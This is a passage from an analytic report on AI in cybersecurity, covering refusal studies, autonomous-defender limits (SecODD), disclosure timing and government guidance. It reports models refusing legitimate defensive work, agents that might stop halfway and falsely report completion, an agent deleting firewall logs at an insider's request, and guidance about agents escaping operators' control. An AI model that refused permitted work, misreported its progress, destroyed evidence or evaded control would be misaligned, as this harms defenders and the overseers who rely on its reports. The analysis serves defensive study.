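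Price also matters. At advertised rates, a long simulated attack on AISI's practice network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese. The models did not get equally far, so these are not prices for the same result. But the difference would matter to criminals and to a small security team that wants to attack its own network every week.

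### When safeguards refuse defenders

Safeguards also block people protecting their own systems, because a question about how an attack works looks much the same whoever asks it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) answered 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live networks against professional attackers.

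The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but they refused urgent work much more often: 43.8% of requests about system hardening, 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis. Claude refused 19.5% of its requests, about three times Llama's rate.

Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. Students who said they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). Removing these statements and resending the requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers also claim to have permission.

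The true refusal rates are probably lower, because Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't help". In a check of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The sample must have contained far more refusals than the full set, so the other figures shouldn't all be cut by the same proportion. Also, not every request was clearly defensive. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a cautious human expert might have hesitated too.

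Newer models still refuse some defensive work, though nobody seems to have measured how much. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company.

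Anthropic's own figure is weak evidence about such cases because most sessions have nothing to do with security. The company reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions. If 3% of sessions were security work and the safeguards activated in every one of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%. Anthropic described the safeguards as stricter than it would like and adjusted them in September.

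Verified access solves part of the problem if a company arranges it before an attack. Hugging Face recommends also having a capable model ready to run in-house, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A refusal could do more harm when the defender is an autonomous agent. An analyst can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might stop halfway and still report that it had finished. A company that tests an agent in shadow mode should therefore include real malware and real attack commands, so that it can find refusals before a break-in.

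### How fast to report flaws

Slower reporting is another way to keep attack methods from spreading before defenders are ready. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. By convention, they have 90 days before the finder publishes the details.

Attackers may find a flaw while its discoverer waits to report it. In May, Anthropic had confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding any given flaw. If Anthropic held all 827 back for three months, attackers would find about 25. If better tools raised the chance to 10% a month, they would find about 224. Slow reporting therefore gets riskier as attackers' models catch up.

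Sending all the reports at once would not prevent most of this if volunteers already have more reports than they can handle. In that case, holding reports back does little harm, provided the finder sends the most dangerous ones first. It does much more harm when a project has engineers to spare, so it makes sense to set the pace for each project separately. A deadline shorter than 90 days would put pressure on slow companies, but attackers would also get the details of flaws that overworked volunteers had not yet fixed.

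Keeping a bug report private doesn't help if the fix is public. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in the code before it reaches users. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between September 17 and October 26. In every case, the model reverse-engineered upcoming fixes to build a web page that could steal a file from anyone who opened it in that version.

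Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Setting up the experiment cost over $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Both browsers already update weekly, but that still leaves several days for an attack that takes 12 hours to prepare.

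### The case for wide access

Some security writers think restricting models is the wrong goal. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap, so organizations should prepare instead. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* similarly calls for moving the discussion beyond denying attackers the best models.

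Uren's argument was premature in June. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By late August, the argument was much stronger for a model like Mythos Preview, but not for the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI still restricted. Restricting a model seems to have delayed attackers by a few months, and developers have to do it again with each new model.

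A stronger version of the argument is that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports both sides. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks open models help defenders, and the July intrusion is a good example. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster. Delangue's company distributes open models, while American AI companies lose customers to them. Lawfare cites a source who told Axios that every few months, leading labs or their allies lobby the US administration to ban open-weight models.

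Whether wide release of a new tool helps attackers or defenders more depends on which side can act on it sooner. It would probably help a software company that fixes its own product within days and harm a hospital that has to wait for a supplier's patch. Giving defenders early access does not help the hospital much unless its supplier gets access too.

Admitting many more software suppliers to vetted programs would help both without immediately giving attackers the same tools. But it would also give attackers more logins to steal, and someone would have to check thousands of applicants, including small firms with no security staff.

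## Limiting what autonomous defenders may do

Keeping strong models from attackers gives a company a few extra months before it must decide what its machines may do unattended. It can hand over authority in small pieces, as a carmaker may let a car drive itself on highways in good weather and return control to the driver otherwise. Kang and colleagues apply this idea to cyber defense in SecODD, named after the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car. A company using SecODD declares an operating envelope of assets, times, data and actions within which an autonomous defender may act, and people make the decisions outside it.

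### The operating envelope

Kang and colleagues give an example of an envelope that a large company might declare:

| | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines that run no live services, isolated test accounts | Administrator roles on live systems, customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
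| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observing, alerting, slowing traffic, isolating one machine | Revoking every credential, changing policy across several organizations' systems |

Each permission covers a combination of all four. An agent might be free to isolate a test machine on a normal afternoon but have to ask first if the machine holds trade secrets or a migration is under way. If the agent has no current information about planned changes, it can only give advice.

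The envelope leaves openings for attackers. An intruder who learns that automatic containment stops during maintenance will attack during maintenance. The example also excludes customer-facing servers, which attackers exploited within hours in the React case. Kang and colleagues therefore allow exceptions. The agent can get temporary permission to isolate a live server if there is a severe sign of ransomware and recent proof that the systems involved are in a trusted state. These exceptions bring back much of the danger, because a harmless program that renames thousands of files also looks like severe ransomware.

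The agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, a person approves each proposal. In the reversible state, the agent acts alone, but staff must be able to undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes drastic actions that somebody authorized in advance, and people must review them afterward. In the halt state, the agent is suspended and keeps almost no authority.

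Operators must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels. If the only off switch requires a login and the agent has locked the login system, nobody can reach the switch. Even in the high-impact state, the agent would not be fully autonomous, because Kang and colleagues also want two people to approve any action that affects accounts, customer-facing systems or several organizations at once.

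They also measure human oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. A company would estimate it from on-call records, tests of the override channels and logs of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts. This is more informative than a policy stating that a human is on the loop, because it can show, for example, a drop from 90% at noon to 30% at midnight.

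The action threshold depends on how likely somebody is to override the agent in time. As before, a wrongful isolation costs $5,000 if somebody lifts it within half an hour and $50,000 otherwise. With a 90% chance of a timely override, the average cost is $9,500, and the threshold against the slow intruder is 16%. With a 30% chance, the average cost is $36,500 and the threshold is 42%. An agent whose alerts are real 32% of the time would be ready in the first case but not in the second.

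But a company with nobody awake to override the agent also has nobody awake to stop an intruder. If the slow intruder has eight hours to do $800,000 of damage, the threshold at a 30% chance of override drops to about 4%. Kang and colleagues count a low override probability only against the company that let the agent act. A company that followed their scoring closely might switch containment off at night, when it most needs the protection. The override probability also measures only whether a person could step in, not whether that person would recognize a mistake.

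### Seven conditions for due care

To claim that it took due care, a company must meet seven conditions:

1. It has declared its envelope, with a version number and a list of forbidden actions.
2. It has authorized high-impact actions in advance, and qualified people review them within a set time.
3. Independent tests, both in shadow mode and with simulated attackers, cover the agent's work inside the envelope.
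4. Logs that the agent cannot alter record what it saw, which model version ran and what it did.
5. Staff install safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff can override the agent through several channels, and rehearse this and the rollback on a published schedule.
7. The company reports incidents to the responsible authority within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

These conditions would give investigators something to check after an accident, but Kang and colleagues do not propose them as legal immunity. The list has no maximum error rate, so a company could meet all seven conditions with an agent that is usually wrong, as long as it had tested the agent and kept the results. The action threshold could serve as the standard an agent must meet in testing.

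The fifth condition can also discourage caution. CrowdStrike's faulty rule did so much damage in 2024 because it reached every customer at once. A company that tries each update on a few machines first might miss the vendor's deadline and lose its claim to due care.

### The migration mistaken for ransomware

The main example is the case mentioned earlier, in which an agent mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware and disconnects the server. While in the reversible state, the agent also ends all open sessions and freezes a service account (an account that programs use to log in to other systems).

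Investigators then establish which state the agent was in, whether it acted inside its envelope, what evidence each party holds, which conditions failed and what has to change. The action fails the envelope check because nobody had added the migration to the envelope. It passes the other checks because at least 95% of the required records exist, staff could have overridden the agent in time, and they had rehearsed the rollback. Most of the responsibility falls on the company for not telling the agent about the migration, though the supplier should have tested how its product reacts when the data change.

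Kang and colleagues summarize such a case in a score:

*α* × (1 if outside the envelope) + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × (1 if a due-care condition failed)

Here *P* is the override probability, and whoever sets the policy chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. With all weights set to 1, a *P* of 90% and no failed conditions, the isolation scores 1.1. The same isolation inside the envelope would score 0.1. Investigators can use the score to organize an investigation, but not to calculate damages.

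Afterward, the company would limit the agent to giving advice whenever information about planned changes was missing, require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspend the agent's authority if it kept making the same mistake on the same type of system. These measures are sensible, and requiring two signs would also make it harder for an attacker to stage a false alarm.

The example shows how an audit would work, but not that SecODD prevents mistakes. Kang and colleagues call their evaluation analytic. The passes and failures follow from what they assumed about the case, and they did not run an agent or take measurements in a SOC. A better test would replay a year of a company's alerts with and without an envelope, and count both the wrongful isolations the envelope prevented and the real attacks it let run longer.

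In the example, Kang and colleagues also mistakenly treat freezing a service account on a critical system as reversible, though they list it as a high-impact action. Unfreezing an account takes a moment, but programs on other servers may have failed in the meantime because they could not log in. The stricter classification would have required two people to approve the freeze. Nobody did, so the human-oversight check would also have failed.

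If the people who designed the categories can misclassify an action, a busy SOC will too. The mistake arose partly because the agent took three steps at once, and a combined action is only as reversible as its least reversible step. It is safer to classify each command separately and let the agent isolate a server without also freezing its accounts.

### An order of deployment

A company can turn these ideas into a sequence in which each step depends on evidence from the one before.

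| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record what it would have done | Its proposals are right more often than the action threshold requires |
| Approval | Prepare actions for an analyst | Staff have isolated and restored real machines in drills, within the time limit |
| Small reversible actions | Hold a session or isolate a workstation, up to a cap | Few mistakes in live use, and staff notice mistakes planted to test them |
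| Larger reversible actions | Isolate chosen servers, up to a cap | None. Wiping disks and revoking every credential stay with people |

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy an action should get: its consequence, reversibility, urgency, ease of verification and exposure to an adversary. Limits on autonomous defenders tend to leave out the last two. For example, blocking an internet address is minor, urgent and easy to undo, but an attacker who can make traffic seem to come from a supplier can trick the agent into blocking the supplier.

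How much evidence shadow mode must produce depends on the threshold. If every proposal turns out to be right, a company can be 95% confident that the agent exceeds the threshold after this many proposals:

| Action threshold | Correct proposals needed in a row | Time at 16 proposals a day | Time at one proposal a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Less than a day | 5 months |
| 92% | 36 | 3 days | 3 years |
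| 99% | 299 | 19 days | 25 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6 months | 250 years |

If one of the proposals is a mistake, the number required rises from 299 to about 470. An agent as accurate as Canale's, with 14 of 16 daily actions correct, could pass the 50% threshold in one day if the 16 alerts were unrelated. In practice, one attack can cause several alerts, so a company should wait longer than the table indicates. It should also test the agent separately on each type of machine, because an agent that is excellent with laptops may be poor with database servers.

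Missed attacks take longer to measure than false alarms. To be 95% confident that an agent misses fewer than 10% of attacks, a company needs to see it catch 29 in a row. At one real attack a month, this would take more than two years. A team of testers could stage 29 attacks in a few weeks. Some of these should be of kinds that nobody used to tune the agent, since Canale's system did far worse on those.

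In shadow mode, an agent only records the actions it would take, so staff don't find out what those actions would break, such as a payment system that depends on an isolated server. Staff have to learn this by isolating real machines at a quiet time and restoring them. Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's authority if a rehearsal failed or took too long. But they time the recovery from the start of the rollback, which leaves out the hours before anyone notices the mistake. In the case AT&T Cybersecurity described, SentinelOne had blocked a program that a business depended on, and nobody objected until the next morning, so a two-minute rollback would have made little difference.

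Agents can also compound their mistakes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Capping how many actions an agent can take in a given period limits the damage. If Defender had been able to disable only three accounts an hour, 15 of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's staged intrusion would have kept working at first. In a real attack where the intruder controls all 18, the same cap would let the intruder keep using the other 15, so the system should page a person as soon as it reaches the cap.

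The company also needs a rule for withdrawing an agent's authority. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time and acts 16 times a day makes a mistake about every 12 days. If each mistake sent it back to a 19-day test, it would spend more time being tested than in use. The company could instead suspend an agent after three mistakes in 100 actions. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would then have about a 1% chance of suspension in any 100 actions, while one whose error rate had risen to 5% would have an 88% chance. A single very harmful mistake, such as locking out the administrators, should also lead to suspension.

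Each update to the model requires a new round of testing, because results from the old version are weak evidence about how the new one will behave. If the vendor replaces the model every month and each version needs 19 days in shadow mode, a tested version is in use for only 11 days out of 30. The company can shorten the test by replaying recorded alerts to the new version, or keep the old version running while it tests the new one.

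### What governments advise

Official guidance supports this kind of sequence and is stricter in some ways. Australia's cyber security center wrote the main document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. It recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases and rolling them back after failures. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Under the guidance, high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, always need approval.

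The six agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, and so destroys evidence. A patching agent doesn't need to delete logs, so narrower permissions would have prevented this without requiring a person to approve each patch.

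The guidance also tells organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out letting an agent isolate a production server, however well the agent did in tests. But the document is mainly about agents built on language models, so a company could follow it closely and still let conventional security software disable accounts without approval.

For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Ghanem proposes a way to measure that. A company could adapt it by dividing the rate at which the second agent approves the first agent's mistakes by the rate at which it approves planted mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the agents fail independently. If the ratio is 5, the second agent is five times as likely to approve the first agent's mistake as a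 planted one.

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the same five countries, issued a statement that *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) calls a rare call to action. The alliance urged companies to adopt AI (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). That advice need not contradict the May guidance, because a company can use AI to search its code or sort alerts without letting it act alone. In August, the British agency again recommended human oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

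NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is about agents that escape their operators' control. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies advise giving an agent only the access it needs, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to stop it quickly. They expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, so they advise testing the controls before relying on them.

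These practices don't fully fit defensive agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set for it. This definition excludes an agent that isolates the wrong server while acting within its permissions. It also excludes an agent that follows text planted by an attacker, because the agencies count such actions as instructed. These are the two most likely failures of an autonomous defender, but the advice on access and shutdown would still limit the damage from both.

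### Does advance authorization restrain autonomy?

In its November 30 alert on AI-driven attack tools, CISA asks organizations to designate "authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident". According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the FBI promoted a six-step program called Countershift the next day, whose aims include a faster response. The news summary in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) includes the phrase "advance authorization".

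CISA's request is fairly modest. It is one of ten recommendations, most of them about basics such as patching and network segmentation. It calls for authorizing people, and the alert does not mention autonomous defenders. The actions also have to be tested, which would rule out isolating a server if nobody had tested that step.

Authorizing human responders in advance weakens the case for autonomy. Suppose a 30-minute review includes 10 minutes of investigation and 20 minutes of looking for the system's owner. If the owner has already agreed, the fast intruder has only 10 minutes and does $150,000 of damage instead of $450,000. The threshold for acting without review then rises from 10% to 25%. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, similarly tells companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing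 would cost, which roughly correspond to *F* and *L*.

However, a list of approved and tested containment actions also gives a company what it needs to automate them. Once the owner has agreed that an analyst may isolate the server at any time, somebody can replace the analyst with software and argue that the owner has already consented. A manager can also cite the official advice. Authorization meant to help people act faster could then lead the company to hand the work to software sooner, without anyone having decided that the software was ready.

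A company can prevent this by writing down who or what may act. The owner's consent could name the analysts on duty and state that software needs separate consent, based on its own test results. The consent could also expire after, say, six months, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to produce new evidence. Most permissions last until somebody removes them, which is part of why delegation is hard to reverse.

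### Who could enforce limits

Companies can ignore nearly all of this advice. In the two-firm game, each firm delegates because doing so saves it $1 million a year whatever the other firm does. A rule changes that incentive if it raises the cost of delegating by more than $1 million a year, binds both firms, or lets each firm check on the other. A rule that does none of these mainly adds paperwork. Removing the incentive isn't always desirable, since both firms gain from delegating if few attackers move from one to the other.

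Limits on what autonomous defenders may do can also reduce the harm without removing the incentive to delegate. If the limits cut each firm's accident costs from $2 million to $400,000 without slowing the defenders, two firms that both delegated would each pay $4.4 million instead of $6 million.

Legal liability matters most when accidents harm outsiders. In the earlier example of a company whose customers bore half of its accident losses, liability for that half would turn its $500,000 gain into a $500,000 loss. In the two-firm game, each firm already bears its own accident costs, so liability changes nothing unless the damages exceed the harm. Courts may also hold companies liable for responding too slowly, which would encourage them to deploy autonomous defenses. Lazer and colleagues note that existing accountability mechanisms were largely designed for AI that doesn't act autonomously.

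Suppliers often limit their liability by contract. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike for about $500 million over the 2024 failure, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped damages at less than $10 million. In 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed. A new EU directive makes software makers liable, without proof of fault, for defective products sold from December 9, 2026. It covers injuries and damage to private property and data, so a company cannot use it to recover sales lost because an agent disconnected its server.

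An insurer with many customers could have a better reason than any one firm to discourage excessive delegation, because it also pays when an attacker moves from one customer to another. Suppose the insurer covers both attacks and accidents. When one customer delegates, the insurer saves $3 million in attack losses and pays $2 million for accidents, but it also pays for any displaced attacks that hit its other customers. In the game, where all the avoided losses move elsewhere, delegation costs the insurer money if more than a third of those losses fall on its other customers. An insurer with a small market share has almost the same incentives as the firm that delegates. One that covers attacks but not accidents would want its customers to delegate sooner. Insurers do little to limit delegation if they ask only whether a company has an AI policy.

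Procurement rules can reach many companies through one supplier. If a large government buyer required security products to have caps, a separate switch for each action and human approval for drastic actions by default, vendors would probably build these into the version they sell to everyone. This would make a difference only if customers could not turn approval off, or if most left it on. Requiring vendors to supply a document about responsible AI would not make a difference. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, so those agencies could have enforceable limits before companies do.

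Mandatory outage reports could make secret delegation less attractive. In the monthly version of the game, a firm exposed by an accident and a public report after one month would save about $83,000 and then lose $1.8 million over the rest of the year. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires many important organizations to report significant incidents in stages, within 24 hours, 72 hours and a month, and its definition of an incident includes disruptions that no attacker caused. But these reports go to authorities, so competitors may never see them, and publishing exactly which containment settings failed would help attackers. A regulator could publish yearly totals of outages caused by automated defenses. The totals would not expose individual firms, but they would give everyone better evidence about accident costs.

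Most autonomous cyber defenses would escape the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, logging and accuracy requirements that bind every competitor. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, but a recital in the 2024 text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The duties therefore leave the two-firm game unchanged for ordinary security software. A system that also controlled equipment, for example by closing a valve in a waterworks when it suspected an intruder, might be covered. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
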